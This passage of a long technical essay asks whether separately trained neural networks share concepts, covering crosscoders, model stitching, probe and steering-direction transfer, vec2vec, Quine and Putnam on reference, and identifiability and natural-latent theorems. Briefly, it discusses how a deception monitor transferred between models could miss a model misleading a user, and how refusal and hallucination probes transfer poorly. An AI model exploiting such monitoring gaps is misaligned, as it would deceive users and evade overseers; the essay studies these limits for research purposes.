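which is lowest at v = b − λ/2, or at v = 0 if *b* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the crosscoder gives the feature a length of 0.8 in A and 0 in B. It would therefore count the concept as specific to A, even though B has it too.

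The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. A single feature with a length of 0.8 in both models adds 1.6λ to the loss when it is active. Two separate features, one for each model, add 0.8λ each, for the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if the dictionary has spare capacity, one concept can appear as two model-specific features.

Penalising the combined length √(‖eᵢᴬ‖² + ‖eᵢᴮ‖²) would reduce the shared feature's penalty to about 1.13λ. But it would also reduce the penalty for merging two different features that are usually active together. With either penalty, a researcher who finds a model-specific feature should check the other model directly, for instance by training a probe for the same concept.

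*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applied crosscoders to language models with different architectures, which it describes as the first such use. It also introduced the **Dedicated Feature Crosscoder**, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. This makes it better at finding features that only one model has, and the paper concludes that the method can identify meaningful differences in how models behave. The division guarantees that a feature in A's section isn't used to reproduce B's activations, but not that B lacks the concept, since B might represent it through a feature in its own section.

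Universal sparse autoencoders, which Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues proposed in 2025, also use one set of features for several models. The autoencoder computes the features' coefficients from one model's activations and uses them to reconstruct the activations of all the models. A feature helps reconstruct the other models' activations only if its activity in the first model predicts something about them. This requirement is a demanding test of whether the models carry the same information about an input, but two features that nearly always occur together would pass it even if they detected different things.

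### Fur and dogs

Olah and colleagues' example of fur and dogs shows how large this problem can be. Suppose a feature in model A detects the texture of dog fur, a feature in model B detects the bodies of dogs, and a researcher compares them on a million photographs. For simplicity, each feature is either fully active (1) or inactive (0).

| Photographs | Number | Fur feature in A | Dog feature in B |
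| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dogs | 50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Rugs that look like dog fur | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Hairless dogs | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else | 949,800 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature is active on 5.01 per cent of the photographs, and both are active on 5 per cent. The correlation is therefore

ρ = (0.05 − 0.0501²) / (0.0501 × 0.9499) ≈ 0.998

Any method that relies on correlated activity would pair these features, although their correlation is −1 on the 200 photographs of rugs and hairless dogs alone.

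Collecting more photographs of the same sort wouldn't help, because the correlation would stay at 0.998. A smaller sample could be more misleading, since 1,000 random photographs have about an 82 per cent chance of including no rugs or hairless dogs, which would make the match look perfect. Looking at the photographs that activate each feature most strongly might not help either, since nearly all of them would show ordinary dogs.

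Some neurons in a language model may agree on common inputs but respond to different rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggested this as one explanation for the many near-duplicate neurons they found within a single model. Very few of these neurons had nearly identical weights, which fits this explanation but would also fit if the duplicates compute the same thing with independent errors.

Disagreement on rare inputs doesn't always mean that the models have different concepts. Paulo and Belrose describe how a dictionary may contain a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The specific feature can then activate on "lion" in place of the general one. If a second dictionary has no separate feature for "lion", the two general features will differ on that word even if both dictionaries describe the same model.

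For a deception feature, the rare inputs may matter most. Most descriptions of deception in ordinary text are about people, for example in novels and news reports. Two features could agree on nearly all of these and differ when the model itself is misleading a user. If someone transferred a monitor to a new model because the two features had a correlation of 0.998, the monitor could miss the deception it was meant to detect.

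Putnam imagined showing Archimedes experiments in which the false gold behaved differently from gold. A researcher can likewise test two features on inputs where they should differ, but she first has to think of such inputs, and the weights can help her do that. If the feature in model A receives input only from texture features, while the feature in model B receives input from features for snouts and legs, she has good reason to test both on a hairless dog.

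## Translating one model's representations into another's

Two features can be active on nearly the same inputs and still detect different things, as the fur and dog features did. A more demanding test is whether a state from one model can serve the same function in another. Suppose a researcher translates an English model's state for "France" into the activation space of a German model and substitutes it for the German model's state for "Frankreich". If the German model's behavior doesn't change, the two states are interchangeable, at least for the task she tested.

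### Stitching two networks together

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced **model stitching** in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed the method further. They take the bottom layers of one trained network, B, and the top layers of another, A, and freeze all the weights. They then train a simple joining layer *s* between the two parts, and measure

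penalty = (lowest error of A_top(s(B_bottom(x))) over all allowed s) − (error of A)

If the penalty is close to zero, B's bottom layers can replace A's. The choice of joining layer, *s*, determines which differences between the networks affect the penalty. If *s* can only rotate the activations, a stretch may raise the penalty, whereas a linear *s* can undo the stretch.

Bansal and colleagues stitched image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. It rose by up to 5 points when one network was trained with labels and the other without. CKA scores for the same kinds of pairs were inconsistent and sometimes close to 0. Stitching is less easily distorted by parts of a representation that a network doesn't use. In the XOR example, the idle neuron in network A+ dominated its geometry, but a joining layer can give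 that neuron zero weight.

Interchangeability can also hold in only one direction. A model that distinguishes elms from beeches can supply everything needed by a model that doesn't, but not the other way around. Bansal and colleagues count this asymmetry as an advantage because it lets them say that one representation is better than another. They found, for example, that a network improved when they replaced its bottom layers with those of a network trained on more data. But sharing a concept is symmetric, so showing that two models share one requires stitching in both directions.

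### Whether the joining layer does the work

The joining layer is trained, so it might build the information that the top network needs instead of translating it. In the XOR example, network A ends by adding its two neurons, and network B ends by subtracting twice its second neuron from its first. If A's neurons feed into B's last step through a joining layer that turns (a₁, a₂) into (a₁ + a₂, 0), the stitched network gets all four answers right, so the penalty is zero. But the joining layer has already computed the answer by adding A's neurons, and B's last step only passes it on.

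Bansal and colleagues use two controls against this. They allow only simple joining layers, such as linear ones, and check that the same kind of layer can't make an untrained network perform well. Stitching an untrained bottom to a trained top gave a high penalty, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes stitching from a random network to measure how much the joining layer learns by itself. These controls rule out a joining layer that could solve the task from almost any input, but not the XOR case, in which the layer is linear and depends on what A has already computed.

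Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed into a much earlier layer of another. They suggest that the joining layer finds states that differ from those the receiving network expects but lead to similar results. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), joining layers trained to minimise task error produce states far outside the receiving network's normal range. When such joining layers are used to measure similarity, a layer could even be rated more similar to some other layer than to itself.

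That paper favours **direct matching**, which trains the joining layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activations. Direct matching correctly rejects the stitch from A to B. A's activations are (0, 0) for both inputs whose answer is 0, while B's are (0, 0) for one and (2, 1) for the other, and no joining layer can map the same state to two different ones. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that direct matching can also be too strict, because it doesn't consider which parts of a state the later layers use. It would reject a stitch from A to A+ because A's activations don't determine the value of the idle neuron, even though nothing depends on that neuron. As a compromise, this paper proposes training the joining layer so that the stitched network imitates the receiving network in the layers after the join.

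### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Luca Moschella and colleagues found a way to connect models without training a joining layer, which they present in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They choose a set of inputs a₁, …, a_k, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar its activations are to those for each anchor:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k)))

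Suppose a model has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for "ice", (0, 1) for "iron" and (0.8, 0.6) for "water". If "ice" and "iron" are the anchors, the relative representation of "water" is its cosine with each of them, (0.8, 0.6). A second model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with "ice" at (0, 1), "iron" at (−1, 0) and "water" at (−0.6, 0.8). Its activations for "water" differ from the first model's, but their cosines with the anchors are again 0.8 and 0.6. A classifier trained on the first model's relative representations would therefore work on the second's.

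The descriptions agree only if the models differ by a rotation or a change of scale. If the second model also stretched the "ice" axis threefold, "water" would have cosines of about 0.97 and 0.24. The descriptions also depend on the anchors. If there are too few anchors, or they are all metals, "water" and "milk" might get the same description. Moschella and colleagues say the effect of anchor choice needs more research.

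Relative representations resemble Laakso and Cottrell's proposal that a state's content lies in its distances from other states, but they compare each state only with a few chosen ones, called anchors. Fodor and Lepore's complaint therefore applies to the anchors. The method requires assuming that an anchor such as "ice" in one model corresponds to "ice" in the other before it can be used to find other correspondences.

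### Moving probes and steering directions

A researcher who has a deception probe for one model may want to use it on a new model without collecting new examples. She usually can't apply the probe's direction, φ, unchanged, because two representations can have the same shape without encoding information along the same directions, as *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explains. If T translates the new model's activations, h_new(x), into the old model's space, she can instead calculate φ · T(h_new(x)). Researchers also try to transfer steering directions, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

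In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that activations can be mapped between separately trained models. Each of their main models was trained on text in a single language, and an audit found that the non-English training text contained at most 0.1 per cent English. For each pair of languages, they found the rotation that best mapped one model's activations for about 4,000 sentences onto the other model's activations for the translations. On new sentences, the rotated activations were closest to those for the correct translation 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation. A general linear map had a smaller average error but matched sentences to the correct translation less often.

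They then tested whether the receiving model could use a rotated state. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is", rotated its state for "France", and put the result into the German model at the name of a different country. This made the capital of the country in the English prompt more probable in 85 per cent of cases. The same happened in 98 per cent of cases with states from the German model itself, about half with random states, and less than half with unrotated English states. Across five target languages, the rate for rotated states ranged from 66 to 85 per cent.

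The joining-layer objection is weak here, because a rotation can't compute a capital from a country, and Zhou and colleagues had fitted the rotation to whole sentences from other texts. But they counted a result as a success if the right capital became more probable, even if the German model didn't name it. Their method also started from sentences paired with their translations, so it assumed that the sentences in each pair had the same meaning.

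Results for other concepts are more mixed. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) connects the representation spaces of different models, and they test this by moving steering directions from small models to large ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters also work in the 8-billion-parameter version. But models from one family usually have similar designs and training data, so these are favourable cases for transfer.

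Even between models in the same family, some directions fail to transfer. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained affine maps between models of different sizes and used them to move directions that make a Gemma model reply in a particular language. The directions for some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all, and those for common languages tended to transfer better.

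Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 models. Structural features, such as one that activates on the last comma in a list, stay active when someone rewrites a sentence about fruit as one about pets, while semantic features don't because they respond to the subject matter. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Features for water and deception would presumably be semantic, so we can't easily predict from an average score whether either would transfer. However, sorting features into these two kinds was noisy, and Chen and colleagues judged transfer by correlations rather than interventions.

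In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested their method on 42 ordered pairs of models from three families. The method learns both which layers correspond and how to translate activations between them. It usually matched each layer in one model with a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and restricting each match to a single layer made the translations worse. A concept in one model may therefore not correspond to any single layer in another.

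On average, 81 to 85 per cent of the translated states were closer to the correct state in the target model than to any other. But probes for hallucination scored only 0.66 to 0.69 on translated states, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this weakness may come from the original probes, since hallucination is hard to detect in any model. Still, a translated state can be closest to the right state among several hundred and lack some of the detail that a particular probe needs. Translations were consistently worse when one of the models was Gemma.

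*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between a Qwen model and a Llama model at several depths, and tested whether the receiving model's output layer could turn the translated states into correct answers to exam questions. This worked only at the top of the network. Zhou and colleagues had instead found the best matches between sentences in the middle layers, but their models shared a design, and finding a matching sentence is easier than writing an answer. A match at the top may also be weak evidence of shared concepts, because a state there mostly has to encode the next word, and both models are trained to predict the same words.

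A probe that transfers well may still not detect what its name suggests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to recognise requests that a model should refuse, then applied them to models derived from the original by further training, without mapping between the models' representations. The probes kept about the same accuracy, and the angle between the two models' directions did not reliably predict whether they would. A probe can still work at a large angle because a direction 60 degrees from the ideal one picks up half the separation between two groups. But the probes tended to fail on harmless requests that sound harmful, and on one of the two test sets they outperformed a classifier that used only the words by much less, so the models may share a response to alarming words without sharing a concept of harm.

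### Translation without paired examples

All these methods require information about which inputs correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues tried to do without it in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They gave their method, vec2vec, a million text embeddings (one vector per text) from each of two models, and the two sets had no texts in common.

Vec2vec learns a map F₁ from the first model's space to the second's and a map F₂ back again, both of which pass through a shared space. Training pushes the maps to meet several requirements at once:

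- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones. The same should hold in the shared space, where embeddings from the two models should look alike.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own space should return almost unchanged, and so should one that goes to the other model's space and back: F₂(F₁(u)) ≈ u.
- Translation should preserve how similar embeddings are to one another.

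Meeting just one of these requirements doesn't guarantee a correct translation. For example, if F₁ turned every text about lakes into one about dogs, and F₂ turned it back, they would meet the round-trip requirement perfectly, but the translation would be useless. When Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero.

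A translation counted as correct if the embedding nearest to it in the target space was the second model's embedding of the same text. The tests used text from the same source as the training data, as well as tweets and medical records. They also included translations to or from CLIP, which was trained partly on images. Six of the 20 directed pairs of text models were an easy test because their embeddings matched at least 99 per cent of the time without translation, so the text-only rows of the table leave them out.

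| Test | Number of candidates | Correct embedding was nearest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text from the training source | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, training source | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Without translation, the 14 harder pairs scored about zero on text from the training source, so vec2vec recovers a great deal from structure alone. Jha and colleagues warn that someone who stole a database of embeddings could use vec2vec to learn about the original documents. For some pairs of models, they extracted information about as many as 80 per cent of the emails in a sample.

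When medical record embeddings were translated from one model, GTR, to another, E5, the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the correct embeddings, but the correct embedding was the nearest one only 1 per cent of the time. The translations presumably landed among the medical records but closest to the wrong patient's record. Vision and language models showed similarly coarse agreement.

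Vec2vec also needs a lot of data. Its accuracy was 1 per cent with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models and 81 per cent with 50,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations instead. The two models' texts in the vec2vec experiments were different but came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages, so each subject was about equally common in both sets. The method might do worse if one model's texts were mostly about rivers and the other's mostly about football.

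### Quine's linguist

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could instead be true of undetached rabbit parts, or of brief stages in a rabbit's life, since these are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but she would have to translate "same" to ask this, and she could translate it to fit any of the three hypotheses.

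Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could each fit everything that speakers are disposed to say, which he called the **indeterminacy of translation**. This resembles the qua problem about the echidna, but Quine went further and claimed that there is no fact beyond the speakers' dispositions about which manual is right.

Vec2vec's success doesn't refute Quine, even though it has less help than his linguist, who can at least see the rabbit. Jha and colleagues score each translation against a known answer, the second model's embedding of the same text, and Quine's rival translation manuals could all pass this test. The manuals all pair a speaker's "Gavagai!" with our "Rabbit!" as whole sentences, but differ on what the words in them refer to. Similarly, a perfect vec2vec would match the two models' embeddings of "there's a rabbit in the garden" without settling whether either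 is about rabbits or rabbit parts.

### Putnam's permutation argument

In 1981 Putnam argued that even fixing the truth value of every sentence wouldn't fix what words refer to. For example, a world might contain only a lake called Windermere, a boat called Swallow and a dog called Rex, with the boat floating on the lake and the dog barking. We could reassign what every word refers to by replacing the lake with the boat, the boat with the dog, and the dog with the lake, and every sentence would keep its truth value.

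| Expression | Usual reference | Reassigned reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Windermere" | the lake | the boat |
| "Swallow" | the boat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the lake |
| "barks" | true of the dog | true of the lake |
| "floats on" | true of the boat and the lake, in that order | true of the dog and the boat, in that order |

Under the reassigned reference, "Rex barks" is still true, because "Rex" now refers to the lake and "barks" is true of the lake. "Swallow floats on Windermere" is true because "floats on" now applies to the dog and the boat. "Rex floats on Windermere" is still false because "floats on" doesn't apply to the lake and the boat.

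The trick works for any number of things. Let I give the usual reference of each expression, and let π be a permutation, a rule that replaces each thing with exactly one thing and leaves nothing out. For any name *a* and predicate P,

I(a) is among the things in I(P) ⇔ π(I(a)) is among the things in π(I(P))

The left side means that "a is P" is true on the usual reference, and the right side means that it is true on the reassigned one. The result also holds for relations and for sentences containing words such as "not" and "every". Putnam also applied the argument to all possible worlds, so that each sentence would be true in the same worlds as before.

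Putnam's earlier account of natural kind terms seems to offer an easy answer. "Rex" refers to the dog because people learned the name in the dog's presence, and the lake had nothing to do with it. Putnam replied that we can reinterpret the words "learned" and "cause" along with the rest. Critics, including Michael Devitt and David Lewis, objected that on a causal theory, causation itself connects the name to the dog, whatever the word "causation" refers to. This objection seems right, although a causal theory still has to explain which of a word's many causes is its referent.

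### One match, many references

Vec2vec can succeed only if the embeddings' structure is asymmetric enough. Suppose two models each have three unlabelled points for the names "Windermere", "Swallow" and "Rex", and the distances between the points are 3, 4 and 5 in both. There are six ways to pair the points across the models, but only one preserves all the distances. If the distances were all equal, all six pairings would fit equally well, and no method could choose among them from structure alone. The square of four points considered earlier can be matched with itself in eight equally good ways. Researchers who work on linear identifiability study a related question, which is when training data determine a representation up to a linear map.

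However, a unique match between two models doesn't determine what either of them refers to. Suppose the states of models A and B match in only one way, and each pair of matched states refers to the same thing. If we apply Putnam's permutation to what both models' states refer to, matched states still refer to the same thing as each other, but both states for "Rex" now refer to the lake instead of the dog. If we apply it to B alone, A's state for "Rex" still refers to the dog, while B's refers to the lake. Neither change affects the distances inside the models, so the match remains unique.

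Structure can determine which state in model B plays the role of a given state in model A without determining what either state is about. This is why a search for the best match can correctly pair "elm" in one model with "beech" in the other when the words are swapped in one model's corpus, but can't distinguish the Earth and Twin Earth models.

### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis offered another way to rule out the reassigned references. In the 1980s he argued that some properties are more **natural** than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Being negatively charged is highly natural, but the property that the reassigned "barks" refers to is not, because its instances have in common only that the permutation puts them in the place of things that bark. Lewis proposed that when two interpretations fit people's use of a word equally well, the correct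 one is the one that assigns it the more natural property.

If this is right, it also helps with matched models, because how natural a property is depends on the world and not on the model. If naturalness rules out a strange interpretation of one model's states, it rules out the same interpretation of the matching states in the other. It would also favour interpreting a feature as being about water rather than about water on weekdays and gin at weekends.

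Putnam had already objected to proposals of this kind. Saying that words refer to natural properties only adds another sentence to our theory, he argued, and a permutation can keep that sentence true as well. Lewis answered, as causal theorists do, that an interpretation has to assign properties that *are* natural, whatever we call them. Putnam remained unconvinced that the world could make some interpretations the right ones, and found the idea mysterious.

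Other critics accept that some properties are more natural than others but doubt that this selects the right interpretations. Lewis measured a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest possible definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to identify. In 2007 the philosopher J. R. G. Williams argued that, by this sort of standard, an absurd interpretation on which our words are about numbers could score better than the one we intend. Wolfgang Schwarz has questioned whether Lewis held that naturalness directly fixes what words mean.

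H₂O and XYZ are presumably about equally natural, so Lewis also needs history or causation to explain why the two Oscars refer to different liquids. A definition of deception in the terms of physics would be very long, and so would definitions of similar concepts, such as saying something false to a person who will believe it. If two models have matching states that fit both descriptions, Lewis's standard gives us little reason to prefer one description over the other.

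## Whether the data force every learner to the same concepts

Researchers found the matches described so far by comparing particular trained models, and the next model might not fit the pattern. If a theorem showed that every learner that predicts the data well must learn the same concepts, two companies could count on their models sharing a concept of water without comparing them. Two bodies of theory come close to such a guarantee. Identifiability theorems start from the last step of a neural network, and the theory of natural latents starts from patterns in the data.

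### What identical predictions guarantee

A language model makes its prediction by comparing its last layer of activations, h(x), with an output vector, g(y), for each token y. The probability that y comes next after the text x is

p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · g(y)) / Σ_z exp(h(x) · g(z))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Engineers call this rule softmax, and many image classifiers use it too, with labels in place of tokens.

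Statisticians call a model identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable, since anyone can shuffle their neurons without changing what they predict. But Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove something weaker about models that use softmax. Suppose two models each have M numbers in their last layer and give every token the same probability after every text. If their output vectors vary enough, an invertible linear map turns one model's last layer into the other's. The proof has four steps:

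1. Take any two tokens, a and b. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator, so log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = h(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).
2. The models agree on these probabilities, so h₁(x) · (g₁(a) − g₁(b)) = h₂(x) · (g₂(a) − g₂(b)).
3. Choose M pairs of tokens, and write the M differences between output vectors as the rows of a square table, D₁ for model 1 and D₂ for model 2. Then D₁h₁(x) = D₂h₂(x).
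4. If both tables are invertible, h₂(x) = D₂⁻¹D₁h₁(x) = A h₁(x).

The map A is the same for every text, because the tables depend only on the tokens.

The tables are invertible only if the differences between output vectors point in M independent directions, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 can easily meet this condition because it chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has far fewer numbers in its last layer. A network that only answers yes or no can't meet it unless its last layer is a single number. Its predictions depend only on h(x) · (g(yes) − g(no)), so if the layer has 100 dimensions, h(x) can vary in 99 independent directions without changing the predictions.

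When the theorem applies, every linear probe on one model's last layer has an exact counterpart on the other's. If φ · h₁(x) measures how much a text is about water, then the direction (A⁻¹)ᵀφ gives the same value in model 2. Distances can still differ between the models, because A can stretch the space as well as rotate it. "Water" might be closer to "ice" than to "iron" in one model but not in the other. So the theorem guarantees the kind of match that CCA detects, but CKA could still be low.

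Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this ideal. In one experiment, networks learned to pick which patch from the bottom half of a photograph belonged with a given patch from the top half. Pairs of these networks became more similar, as measured by CCA, when they had more training data or more neurons. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models' representations using SVCCA. The models' last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers, which fits the theorem, since its guarantee holds only for the last layer. But the four models have different widths and make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

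*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different widths and to output vectors that don't span the whole space. Suppose a model's last layer has three dimensions, but the differences between its output vectors all lie in a plane. The part of the activations at right angles to that plane doesn't affect the predictions, much like the idle neuron in the XOR example. Two models with the same predictions then match linearly only in the parts of their last layers that affect the output.

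Marconato and colleagues also show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. For example, suppose we follow various texts with the question "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a flat surface separates the activations for texts where the most likely next token is "yes" from those where it is "no". If the conditions hold and one model has this property, every other model that makes the same predictions has it too.

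### When predictions are only nearly identical

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of how far two sets of predictions differ is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**:

KL = average over inputs x of Σ_y p₁(y | x) log [p₁(y | x) / p₂(y | x)]

KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ, and it is zero if the predictions are identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as we like even though no linear map comes close to matching their representations.

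A small example shows how this can happen. Two classifiers sort photographs into lakes, rivers, deserts and forests. Each has two numbers in its last layer and places its four labels at equal intervals around a circle, with every photograph in the direction of its correct label. In model 1, the label opposite "lake" is "desert". In model 2, it is "river". If the activations have length 1 and the output vectors have length 10, the models make these predictions for a photograph of a lake:

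| Label | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lake | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| River | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| Desert | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |
| Forest | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The KL divergence between the two models' predictions is about 0.0005, and doubling the length of the output vectors reduces it to about 0.00000004 without changing the activations. No linear map can turn one model's arrangement of activations into the other's, because linear maps keep opposite points opposite. One model places "lake" closer to "river", and the other places it closer to "desert". Relations of this sort might make up a concept, yet the difference hardly shows in the models' predictions.

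Nielsen and colleagues simulated a construction of this kind. As they increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happened with two trained image classifiers of the same design. They had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The average canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly identical predictions, because these two models' predictions differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The networks' last layer also had only two dimensions, so they had to arrange ten labels in a plane. A layer with hundreds of dimensions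 could place trucks near cars, ships and horses at once.

The problem is worst when models are confident. If every photograph has one correct label, a classifier can score almost perfectly however it divides the tiny remaining probability among the wrong labels. Text often constrains a model more, because several words could reasonably come next. After "We went swimming in the", a good model must give substantial probabilities to both "lake" and "river". But Nielsen and colleagues point out that only a few next tokens are plausible in many contexts, so models can still differ in the tiny probabilities they give the others.

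They also define a stricter distance between predictions, based on how the models' log probabilities vary, in which tiny probabilities count heavily. In the lake example, the log probability of "desert" is about −20 in model 1 and −10 in model 2. If the stricter distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is how many numbers each representation contains. With 768 numbers, ε must be below about 0.00065 for the bound to rule anything out. The image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions by this distance and had more similar representations.

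All these results concern the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem, and researchers usually look for features such as deception in those earlier layers.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same probabilistic predictions about some data but explain the data in different ways. Each uses **latent variables**, which are explanatory quantities that nobody observes directly. Quine argued that theories with very different internal structures can make all the same predictions, so Alice can't assume that her variables correspond to any of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee they do, without relying on the design of a network.

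They divide the data into parts, such as X₁ and X₂, and require a latent variable U to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know U, the parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | U) = P(X₁ | U) P(X₂ | U). U therefore accounts for everything that the parts have to do with each other.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out U from either part alone, so U = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a **natural latent**. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. If X₁ and X₂ describe the molecules in two well-separated regions, either one is enough to estimate the temperature. Once we know the temperature, knowing one no longer helps us predict the other.

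Now suppose that Alice's variable U is a natural latent, and that Bob's variable V satisfies mediation. U must then be a function of V, for the following reason:

1. Fix the value of V. Because V satisfies mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. It follows that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But they are always equal, because both are equal to U.
4. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. So U has just one value for each value of V.

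Anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could therefore work out the value of Alice's. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

Alice can get this guarantee only if her variable satisfies the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁, the first part of the data, as his variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation (X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁). He could also use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each part alone, which is what redundancy requires.

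### Two batches of coin flips

Real data seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the remaining uncertainty about a variable by its entropy, in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit. For two parts, the result is

H(U | V) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here H(U | V) is the average uncertainty about U that remains once we know V, ε_med measures how far V falls short of mediation, and ε_red measures how far U falls short of redundancy.

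In their worked example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. She doesn't know the bias, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Let V be the bias. Once she knows V, neither batch helps her predict the other, so mediation holds exactly (ε_med = 0). Let U be the median of the first batch, which records only whether heads or tails came up more often.

The second batch nearly always has the same median as the first, unless the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only over a range of biases about 0.06 wide, where the uncertainty is roughly one bit. This suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem therefore implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

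The median isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out too much of what the batches share. If the first batch contained 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, but someone who knew only the median, and so only that heads were more common, would expect about 750. The bias captures what the batches share, but no finite batch is enough to work it out exactly. Rounding the bias helps, because each batch is then usually enough to work out the rounded value, but coarser rounding discards more of what the batches share.

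Some data have no useful natural latent. If each batch is a single coin flip, the two flips sometimes differ, so the only variable we can work out exactly from either flip is a constant, which can't explain why the flips tend to agree.

### Hidden structure as a natural latent

Putnam's account of water is similar. Suppose a chemist has two jars of liquid from an unfamiliar lake. She can learn the liquid's composition from either jar, and once she knows it, testing one jar teaches her little more about the other. The composition is then approximately a natural latent over the two jars, and it is also what Putnam calls hidden structure, the nature that normal samples of a kind share. On this comparison, his claim that one good sample is enough to fix a kind corresponds to redundancy.

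The comparison fails for Twin Earth in 1750. Nobody could have worked out the liquid's composition from either jar, so redundancy would have failed, and the theorem would have guaranteed agreement only about the properties people could observe.

The guarantee also ensures only that Bob's variable contains the information Alice's concept requires, not that Bob can extract it. Suppose his variable is a photograph of a dog, stored pixel by pixel. If "dog" can be recovered from both parts of Alice's data, and Bob's photograph is one of those parts, then "dog" is a function of Bob's variable. But Bob might still be unable to tell dogs from cats.

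Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect real systems to learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited memory should tend to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. These are reasonable expectations about efficient learners, but they aren't part of the theorem.

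### Approximate agreement and the choice of parts

Both guarantees require two learners to make exactly the same predictions. The approximate version of the natural latents theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell say in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a post about how words can mean the same thing to different people, that they don't yet know how to handle learners whose predictions only roughly agree. Nielsen and colleagues' result shows that the difference between exact and rough agreement can matter, at least for neural networks.

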